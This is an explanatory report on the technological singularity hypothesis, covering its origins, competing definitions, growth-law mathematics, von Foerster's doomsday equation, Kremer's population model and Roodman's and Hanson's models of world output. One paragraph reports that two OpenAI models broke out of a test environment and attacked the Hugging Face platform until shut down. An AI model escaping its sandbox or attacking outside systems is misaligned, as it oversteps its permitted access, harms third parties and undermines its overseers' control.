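# The Singularity Hypothesis and Accelerating Technological Change

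## What a technological singularity is supposed to be

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which accelerating technological progress breaks the earlier pattern of history. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence to cause it, though some have in mind enhanced human brains, or technology and the economy as a whole. The idea dates from the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, popularised it in a 1993 essay, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience with a 2005 bestseller. In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that the singularity had begun. It is hard to say what they meant, because people use the word for quite different claims.

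### Von Neumann's remark

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological progress is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of a founder of game theory and modern computing, who died in 1957. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician and friend of von Neumann, recalls a conversation they had about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

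That single sentence is all there is. Later writers often treat it as von Neumann's own statement. Eden (2016), for instance, calls it "Von Neumann's canonical definition" in *The Singularity Controversy*. But the wording is Ulam's, and Ulam does not say whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". The sentence contains no date, no equation and no mention of a thinking machine. It also describes only an appearance, which is much weaker than a forecast.

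In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, where it is undefined, and its value grows without bound as x approaches zero from above. "Essential singularity" is a narrower term from the theory of functions of complex numbers. In any region around such a point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so knowing that one is near the point doesn't help predict the value. Read strictly, Ulam's phrase therefore refers to losing the ability to predict and doesn't imply infinite growth.

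Nobody can now tell whether Ulam meant "essential singularity" in the strict mathematical sense, since "essential" is also an ordinary word. But on the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's habit of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which hints at the strict sense. Analytic continuation means extending a function beyond the region where one already knows it, and nobody can carry such an extension straight through an essential singularity. So the term implies not only that change is speeding up, but also that past some point the curve so far no longer determines what comes next.

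Eden prefers to trace the metaphor to the black hole instead. In theory, density at a black hole's centre becomes infinite or meaningless, and no light escapes from behind the event horizon that surrounds it. This origin fits Vinge, who drew the comparison with a black hole in the 1980s, better than it fits a conversation between two mathematicians in the 1950s.

### Three versions, three features and nine meanings

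The most useful classification of the later literature is a short one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). He distinguished three schools of thought that all use the term "singularity", each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

- **Accelerating change**, the school of Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form, progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and a forecaster can date future inventions fairly precisely.
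- **The event horizon**, which is Vinge's version. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on them the future will differ in kind. In the strong form that future is absolutely unpredictable: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, one must play chess as well as Deep Blue.
- **The intelligence explosion**, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. In the strong form each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process runs to superintelligence (an intellect far more capable than humans in nearly every field) before physical limits stop it.

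The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and out to 2099. The strong event horizon claim implies that no such forecast is possible, while the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that progress will by then be far above the old curve. Those two claims also conflict with each other, since "superintelligence will arrive very fast" is itself a prediction about what happens once machines outthink people. The Deep Blue argument doesn't establish the strong event horizon claim either, because a weak player who could not have predicted the machine's next move could still sensibly have bet on it to win.

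Eden's think tank, the Sapience Project, addressed the same confusion by looking instead for what the accounts share. It concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This claim is hard to refute, because an account that lacks one of the three can always be dismissed as careless. Still, the list helps identify which part of the hypothesis a critic rejects. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but rejects discontinuity because, on a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity.

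Superintelligence was only implicit in Eden and colleagues' earlier definition, which the philosopher David Thorstad still works from. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he asks of any version of the hypothesis which quantity is supposed to grow, whether its growth accelerates, and whether the acceleration ends in a discontinuity in human history. His argument concerns the intelligence of self-improving machines, but the same questions apply to population, world output or computing power.

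Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* collects nine meanings from the literature. Besides Yudkowsky's three schools, they include technology that speeds up its own development, the mere arrival of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of social organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the moment when growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time. Writers also differ on whether they mean one project racing ahead or the whole economy, and on whether the change takes hours or centuries. Sandberg notes that Vinge's essay alone uses several of these meanings.

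### Feedback loops and the laws of growth

Nearly all of these versions rest on a feedback loop, a process whose output returns as its input. Better computers help engineers design better computers, and a richer society can pay for more research, which makes it richer. A feedback loop alone does not guarantee dramatic change. A savings account is also a feedback loop, since interest earns interest, but it does not lead to a singularity. The outcome depends on how strongly the output of each round affects the next.

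A simple equation captures this. Let A be the level of some technology and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential: the percentage rate stays constant and every doubling takes equally long. If p is below 1, A still rises but its percentage rate falls. If p is above 1, the percentage rate climbs as A climbs, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. With a starting growth rate g, that date lies 1/((p − 1)g) years ahead. At 2% a year and p = 2 it is 50 years away; at p = 1.1 it is 500. So any excess over 1 is enough to produce a singularity on paper, but a slight one puts it off for centuries.

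The case p = 2 is hyperbolic growth. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year. It doubles by year 25. Because it is now twice as large, its growth rate is 4%, and the next doubling takes half as long, ending in year 37.5. The one after that ends in year 43.75. The intervals keep halving, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 50.

Doubly exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself grows exponentially, falls between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Its equation is dA/dt = kA ln A, and if A starts at e (about 2.718), the initial rate is k, again 2%. This growth is super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, but A never reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg points out that raising the logarithm to any power above 1 does produce a true singularity. Squaring it in this example puts the singularity at year 50 again.

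Real growth usually ends in an S-curve, also called logistic growth. It starts out almost exponentially and then levels off as it nears a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

The feedback remains, but the last factor shrinks towards zero as A approaches its ceiling. The limit might be land, customers or, in Sandberg's version for knowledge, a finite stock of facts to discover. The table compares all four laws, with sizes given as multiples of the starting size. Every quantity starts out growing at 2% a year, and the S-curve's ceiling is ten times its starting size.

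| Growth law | Year 25 | Year 40 | Year 50 | Growth rate in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Exponential | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2% |
| Doubly exponential | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 4.5% |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 5 | infinite | 10% |

The rows differ little for the first 25 years, and with noisy data an observer could easily pick the wrong one. The S-curve is the most misleading. After 50 years it is only 7% below the exponential, but after 200 years it has almost stopped growing at 9, while the exponential has passed 50. Thorstad uses this point against forecasts of a singularity, arguing that a period of rapid growth, even hyperbolic growth, is weak evidence that the growth will last through many more orders of magnitude, because many quantities have grown that way for a while and then slowed.

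The reply is that one S-curve can follow another. Sandberg cites work by Meyer and Vallee, who found that long-run growth in fields such as power, manufacturing and typesetting had been faster than exponential, even though it came from separate technologies that each levelled off. They too expected this growth to end, either in some soft regulation or in catastrophe.

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, because each year adds more than the last, but its percentage rate stays constant. At 2% a year, Thorstad calculates, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore assume faster growth, most commonly hyperbolic.

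### What would be discontinuous

A hyperbolic model has an obvious discontinuity where its value becomes infinite, but Sandberg found "few, if any" who consider infinite progress plausible. A possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory has an infinite amount of information accumulating at the end of a collapsing universe. The advocates Thorstad quotes have machines of finite intelligence in mind. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence, and the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

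The fact that nothing can grow to infinity therefore does not refute the singularity hypothesis. Sandberg observes that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity contain infinities too, and physicists take them as marking the limits of the theory. An infinity in a growth model likewise suggests that something outside the model will take over before the date when the model reaches infinity. The infinity is equally consistent with growth levelling off along an S-curve and with a leap to something new.

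Most advocates mean one of two other things. Some expect the economy or technology to shift within a short time to a much faster rate of growth, as happened after the arrival of farming and again after the arrival of industry. Growth would remain finite, and historians could later identify the change in the data. Others expect a limit to prediction, which depends on the forecaster as much as on the world. Such a limit doesn't require superintelligence. In one market model that Sandberg reviews, prices can become chaotic, so that small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially until forecasts are worthless.

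Pure exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date and never changes regime. Any stretch of the curve, suitably rescaled, looks like any other, so no date on it stands out as a singularity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, nevertheless applies the word to exponential growth in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". On this view, the limit to what an observer can predict might always lie some way ahead, so the observer would never cross it.

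These distinctions help make sense of the announcements in 2026 that the singularity had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in a letter that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st, though they also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was a jump in business creation, including a 50% rise in new sign-ups to Stripe over the year before. Such a jump is the right kind of evidence for a change of growth regime, but one company's customers are a small sample of the world economy.

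Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun. In the published text of that lecture, *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) uses the term to mean that AI speeds up science and technology so much that humans struggle to keep up. Clark quotes Vinge on the point where "our models must be discarded" but then forecasts faster scientific progress and great wealth. Someone who held the strong event horizon claim could not make such forecasts.

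Altman had said much the same in July, days after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Interviewed for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, said that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. He granted that the OpenAI models had escaped, but said they had been pursuing a task that people gave them until OpenAI shut them down.

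## How population growth fed on itself

Long before anyone thought of machines that design machines, human population growth followed a similar feedback loop. Ideas such as a better plough or a way of storing grain let the land feed more people, and more people have more ideas. Each cycle takes generations but starts with more people than the last, so the loop should speed up. It has left thousands of years of data and has already failed, so it offers a rare chance to see how such a process ends.

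### The doomsday equation

Animal populations, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, often follow an S-curve because crowding slows their growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued in *Doomsday* (1960) that the human growth rate might instead rise with population, because people can communicate. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions and play as one team against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive.

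To test the idea, the three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. This growth is almost exactly hyperbolic, with a growth exponent p of 2.01. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. In late 2026 the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite.

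The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the choice of day a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. The three also ran the curve backwards for fun and found a lone "Adam" living some 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's date for the start of the universe.

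They were serious about the fit and the warning, though. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years from the population figures of his day. They wanted society to set up a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep births level with deaths. In 1960 that meant cutting the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads the paper as suggesting that some such limit would develop. That reading is generous, because the three expected a peoplo-stat to be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish.

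For 1960, with 66.87 years to go, the formula divides 179 billion by 66.87^0.99, or 64.1, which gives 2.79 billion. The table compares this and later results with the real population. For the last comparison, it uses the UN projection for 1 July given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
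| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| July 2026 | 479 | 8.30 |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. The follow-ups listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* include a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The prediction overtook the real population in the mid-1990s, and the gap then grew quickly. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) calculates that under the formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The predicted doomsday date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

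The formula would have failed even if nobody had wanted a smaller family. For 2020, it implies growth of 14% a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so more than half of them would have had to give birth that year. Actual population growth fell below the formula's rate long before it came near that limit.

### Kremer's derivation

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to population data but explained the fit only loosely. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived nearly the same curve from two assumptions.

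One assumption is that everybody can share an idea. A sack of grain feeds only so many people, but any number of farmers can use the same method of rotating crops, and the method costs no more to invent if a million people use it than if ten do. Suppose also that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many others there are. Then twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and the level of technology, A, has a growth rate proportional to population:

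(dA/dt)/A = cN

where c measures how inventive the average person is.

The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: population rises to whatever number technology can feed. Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less. Let total output be AN^α, with α below 1. Output per head is then AN^(α−1), which falls as N rises. Whenever it stands above some subsistence level ȳ the population grows, and whenever it drops below ȳ the population shrinks. In the simplest version this adjustment is instant, so that

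N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people. The growth rate of population is therefore 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology, and substituting cN for the latter gives

dN/dt = [c/(1−α)]N²

That is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, practically the exponent that von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting.

Both assumptions are necessary. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of how many people there were, population would grow only exponentially. And if better farming had made people richer instead of more numerous, the extra food would not have produced extra inventors. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) calls the second assumption, that technology made the pre-industrial world more populous but not significantly richer, the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory. The historical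 record broadly fits this assumption. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) notes that the average standard of living seems to have risen very little for thousands of years, while technology improved and population grew enormously.

Kremer argues that the loop runs through the whole area over which ideas travel, not through single countries, so a populous country need not be an inventive one. Belgium was far richer than Zaire despite having fewer people. It did not have to invent its own technology, because it had the education and institutions to use what others had invented.

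### Kremer's tests

Kremer's data run from one million BC to 1990. If the model is right, a plot of the population's growth rate against its size should be a straight line through zero, and it roughly is until recent decades. The annual growth rate is about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. When Kremer estimated the growth exponent p from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4.

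The early population figures are little more than educated guesses from archaeology, but growth was certainly tiny then, and random errors in the figures would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it. A more serious problem is that technology may speed itself up regardless of the number of people. Kremer calculated that, for this explanation to match the historical record, a doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology did about double in the decades after the Second World War, but growth rates did not rise anywhere near eightfold.

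For better evidence, Kremer compared groups of people who had been isolated from one another. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and split humanity into groups that had almost no contact until after Columbus. If all the groups started with similar technology and population density, those with more land had more people and so more inventors, and by 1500 they should have been more advanced and more densely populated. The table compares the population densities with the predictions of Kremer's model, which he tuned to match the Old World.

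| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither tool and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, only about 680 square kilometres in area, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the odds of all five falling into this order by chance at 1 in 120.

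The order is striking and supports the claim that more people meant faster progress, but the comparison is much weaker evidence for the exact law. It has only five cases, and a large landmass has advantages besides more inventors, such as more species worth domesticating. Population density in the Americas was also six times what the model predicted. To match the Old World at all, Kremer had to make the feedback loop about six times as strong as the world population data suggest.

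### Where the loop broke

On Kremer's figures, world population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s and 1.8% in the 1980s. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), using UN data, puts growth at about 1.2% at the start of the 2000s and 0.8% by October 2025. Growth slowed even as the world got richer, because people were having fewer children than they could afford to feed. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition, and rich countries went through it first.

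Kremer's fuller model explains why this had to happen eventually. Population cannot adjust instantly to technology, so as technology accelerates, births fall behind and output per head starts to climb. The extra income leads to more surviving children in a poor society but tends to lead to fewer in a rich one, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income to care for a child and partly because they invest more in schooling. Once the loop has made people rich enough, output keeps growing but no longer increases the population.

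Cohen complains in Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for that. Von Foerster and his two coauthors didn't foresee that it would happen without much of a control mechanism, because most parents would want fewer children. The United Nations (2024) now expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

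Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, has gone back over the whole record, from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The method is simple and rather good. If population follows a hyperbola, then 1/N falls in a straight line, and the singularity is the year in which that line would reach zero. On such a plot von Foerster's single curve does not fit most of history. Yakovenko finds three phases of growth instead:

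- Until about 3000 BCE growth was exponential and very slow. The population took roughly 3,000 years to triple.
- From then until about 1700 it was super-exponential, but on a path that would have given only 0.8 billion people today and a singularity in the year 3130.
- From 1700 to 2000 it was hyperbolic and much faster, with a singularity due in 2030.

One equation covers the first two phases: dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where T and C are constants. While the population N is small, the first term dominates and growth looks exponential. As N rises, the squared term, which represents the feedback loop, becomes the larger of the two. The third phase needs new constants because the loop became about four times as strong around 1700.

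Yakovenko attributes the break around 1700 to fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But few places outside Britain burned much coal as early as 1700. Kremer had looked for a break at 1800 in a different set of estimates and found one only after leaving out the most recent decades. Both analyses find that growth accelerated for thousands of years, but it is doubtful that a single law of constant strength governed it.

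After 2000 the points rise above the straight line, and hyperbolic growth is over. Yakovenko also predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. There is little reason to believe this forecast, because the decline comes from fitting a curve that is nearly symmetrical about 2030, not from data on births and deaths. The UN figure for July 2026 is already above the predicted peak, although the World Bank data that Yakovenko used run slightly lower, and DataReportal reports that the population is still growing by 69 million a year.

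The break in the loop suggests that a singularity was approaching until falling birth rates prevented it around 1960. World output, which some economists fit with a similar curve, stopped accelerating at about the same time. In the old loop, surplus supported more people, and people produced ideas. A modern economy turns its surplus into machines and comfort instead, and a tractor can replace a dozen farmhands without adding any new ideas.

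The timing fits this argument poorly. People born in 1965 would not have been doing research until about 1990, so a drop in births then cannot explain a slowdown that began in the 1960s. The population also kept rising. In Kremer's simplest model, technology should now be improving 2.7 times as fast as in 1960, because there are 2.7 times as many potential inventors, yet Kremer already had to account for flat or falling productivity growth in the postwar decades. The argument works better if each advance makes the next one harder to find. The growth rate of technology then settles in proportion to that of the population, so slower population growth eventually slows progress too.

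If that is right, the loop could start again without a baby boom, because it only needs higher output to produce more inventors. In the past, this happened through population growth. Rich countries partly substituted for that growth by putting a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot rise for ever. AI that could do research would remove this limit, even if it were no cleverer than a human scientist, provided that more money reliably bought more of it. Growth could then become hyperbolic again until something other than the supply of researchers limited it.

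## Whether world output has followed an accelerating curve

World population left its hyperbolic path in the 1960s, but people kept getting richer, so the world economy kept growing much faster than population. The change in population growth therefore doesn't settle whether the economy still follows a similar curve. The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year.

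The economist David Roodman has made the most careful attempt to fit a curve to world output. He explained the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and in full in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). His series starts in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each ($1.6 billion in all), and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, both at 1990 prices. The table shows the series' average growth rates.

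| Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.08% | 830 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973 to 2019 | 3.4% | 21 years |

Researchers agree that the economy grows far faster now than it did in 1500, but they disagree about whether growth has followed a single law throughout or jumped a few times between steady rates.

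### One curve, with luck built in

Roodman's model takes the first view. Leaving out some technicalities, the growth rate of output Y is

(dY/dt)/Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

The first term represents the feedback loop in which society reinvests part of its output, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. The constant δ, which is slightly negative in the fit, represents wear and tear, including lost knowledge. Apart from δ and the shocks, the equation is the growth law from the start of the report with p = 1 + B, so any B above zero allows a finite-time singularity.

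The model includes random shocks because the effects of chance events compound over time. An ordinary curve fit treats each data point's distance from the curve as independent noise. But a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and if somebody had invented the wheel a thousand years sooner, everything after it might have come sooner too. Roodman adapted mathematics used to price stock options, in which each shock affects all later values. The method also handles unevenly spaced data, with points 5,000 years apart at the early end and nine years apart at the recent end. Roodman also hoped that randomness would make an explosion to infinity possible but not inevitable.

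The best fit has B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is 1.55 and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE vary enormously. In a sample of twenty, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE and others have not done so by 5000 CE. Histories that start from the actual output of 2019 vary much less, with a median explosion year of 2047, give or take 16 years. If the equation is correct, the chance of no explosion at all is about 1 in 10^69.

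Roodman scaled the ancient figures up and down by as much as a factor of 2.7, and the predicted date of the explosion moved only between 2043 and 2050. A consistent bias in those figures would therefore make little difference, but errors that change direction from one century to the next still might. Recent data affect the date more. When Roodman fitted the same model to the series up to 2000, the median date was 2031, so adding the next nineteen years of data delayed the explosion by sixteen years. The date has probably moved later since. On a smooth curve with this exponent, output should be growing by about 9% a year when the explosion is 20 years away, roughly three times the recent rate.

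Roodman also tested the model by using only the data before a given date to simulate what should come next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths simulated from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been refitted to include the earlier jump. From 1960 on, the observations fall in the lower part of the simulated range. If the model were right, they would scatter evenly across the range, without such runs of high and low values. The industrial revolution and the slowdown of recent decades therefore do not look like ordinary noise around one curve, and the slowdown is the part of the record closest to the future that the curve is supposed to predict.

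Roodman still takes the curve seriously because it follows from fairly standard economics. In Robert Solow's 1950s growth model, growth settles at a constant rate only because Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Growth can accelerate if technology, like machinery, instead comes from reinvested output. For example, say an economy with one unit of each input and one of technology produces one unit of output. If it doubles everything, twice the inputs give twice the output, and twice the technology doubles that again, to 4. It can then invest four times as much, so each stock rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output has grown fourfold in the first round and ninefold in the second. Roodman concludes that steady growth is harder to explain simply than acceleration is.

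### A few steady modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, presents the main alternative, which treats history as a short series of exponential growth modes. In this account, growth speeds up only when a faster-growing sector, which may have existed for a long time, becomes large enough to dominate the total. Farming populations, for example, grew for several millennia before they made much difference to world output.

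Hanson fitted this model to 54 data points covering two million years. The mode before hunting measures the growth of the largest animal brains rather than of an economy. Those brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

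If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these ratios, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but in the abstract of a later version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

Hanson's forecast for the next growth mode is less precise than it looks. It rests on three ratios between the growth rates of successive modes, and one of them compares brains with economies, so the record of human output supplies only two. One of those two depends on a growth rate that the world has never reached. Hanson's 6.3 years is the doubling time that industry should eventually reach, because the fit puts the economy in the middle of a slow transition, with the new mode overtaking the old around 2020. Output has never doubled in much less than 14 years, and lately it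 has taken about 21. If 21 years is industry's true doubling time, then industry grows only 43 times as fast as farming, and another step of that size gives a doubling time of six months.

Hanson's alternative fit, a sum of four exponentials, is just as awkward. It describes the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it needs an extra growth mode between farming and industry that Hanson could not identify, and it puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years.

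The predicted dates are even less certain. If each mode multiplies output by a similar factor before the next arrives, the preferred model dates the next mode to 1976 or 1996 based on the two earlier economic modes, and to 2072 based on the growth of brains. Other assumptions give dates up to 2162. The approach has had one success. Using only data up to 1900, the four-exponential version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. This is impressive, but predicting that a shift already under way will continue is easier than predicting a new mode.

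Hanson also fitted a simple hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison is biased toward his exponential models, because each has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

### How much of the record is guesswork

Both readings rely on the same poor early figures. As far as Ben Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Most later work, including Roodman's, relies on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they did not often pull numbers out of the sky. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane judges that the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses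 for most countries.

The output figures rest on further assumptions. Before 1500, Roodman had estimates of world income per head for only two years, 1 and 1000, and assumed that income rose and fell with population between estimates. As a result, the series shows people getting slightly poorer after the Black Death, when Europeans probably got richer. Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who took the link between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and projected it back a million years. *WEEK 2* (DeLong, 2026), the notes for a graduate course, introduces a set of such figures as "guesstimates, and guesses".

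The figures for ancient output are thus mostly population figures multiplied by a near-constant. A good fit to them can't independently confirm Kremer's result for population, because it is nearly the same result. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in DeLong's series rise roughly in line with the size of the economy, but Hanson found separate exponentials in the same series.

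Taking the population figures up to 1700 at face value, Garfinkel estimated that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. Zero means exponential growth and 0.5 is close to Roodman's estimate, so the pre-industrial data are consistent with both exponential and hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel thinks a single transition, spread over the few centuries around the industrial revolution, explains the record at least as well as a hyperbola does. Farming societies depended on plants and muscle for energy, moved goods and news at the speed of wind and animals, and did almost no organised research, so it would not be surprising if their maximum growth rate was lower.

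The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted most of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He argued that if output grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. Nobody believes output grew that much, so growth must have sped up. Christiano conceded that this argument is fragile. An error of around 50% in the estimate for year 1 could mean that output only doubled between year 1 and 1500. At that rate, it would have grown a hundredfold over the previous 10,000 years, which is believable, so the evidence of acceleration disappears.

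Christiano also argued that growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and that a few exponential curves fit those centuries badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would produce much the same pattern. American crops such as potatoes and maize also gave the Old World a one-time boost after 1500.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that much of the critique was aimed at Kremer's exponent, B = 1, although any B above zero leads to a singularity. Replacing the smooth curve with a series of growth modes, as Hanson does, makes little difference. If each mode is a hundred times faster than the last and multiplies output by a similar factor, it lasts about a hundredth as long. Infinitely many such modes then fit into a finite time, so Hanson's model also reaches a singularity if continued far enough. But Roodman conceded that growth may well come in episodes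 and that all of them may already be over.

Garfinkel seems to be right about the data. There is solid evidence that growth accelerated between 1500 and the mid-twentieth century, but not that it accelerated before 1500, so any law would have to be inferred from a single well-measured acceleration.

Newer work on productivity makes a single smooth law look even less likely. Economists normally assume that total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital, grows exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it instead rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. A constant yearly increase corresponds to p = 0 in the growth law used here. For the more distant past, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found periods of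 linear growth, with the slope increasing around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These findings don't directly test Roodman's model, since growth in population and capital can make total output accelerate even when productivity does not. But they point to occasional jumps, as does the break around 1700 that Yakovenko found in the population data.

### What each reading predicts for this century

If output follows Roodman's curve, the acceleration should be obvious. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, calculated in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. Each further year of growth at around 3% is evidence against the model.

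Hanson's modes would give far less warning. In one illustration, a new mode starts to show in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value, an effect that statisticians could easily overlook. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. Steady growth today is therefore no evidence against such a change, and this also makes the theory hard to test. If the industrial revolution was instead a one-off, there is no reason to expect a new mode. Growth would then probably fall gradually to the 2.5% a year or less that Roodman describes as the conventional expectation, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up.

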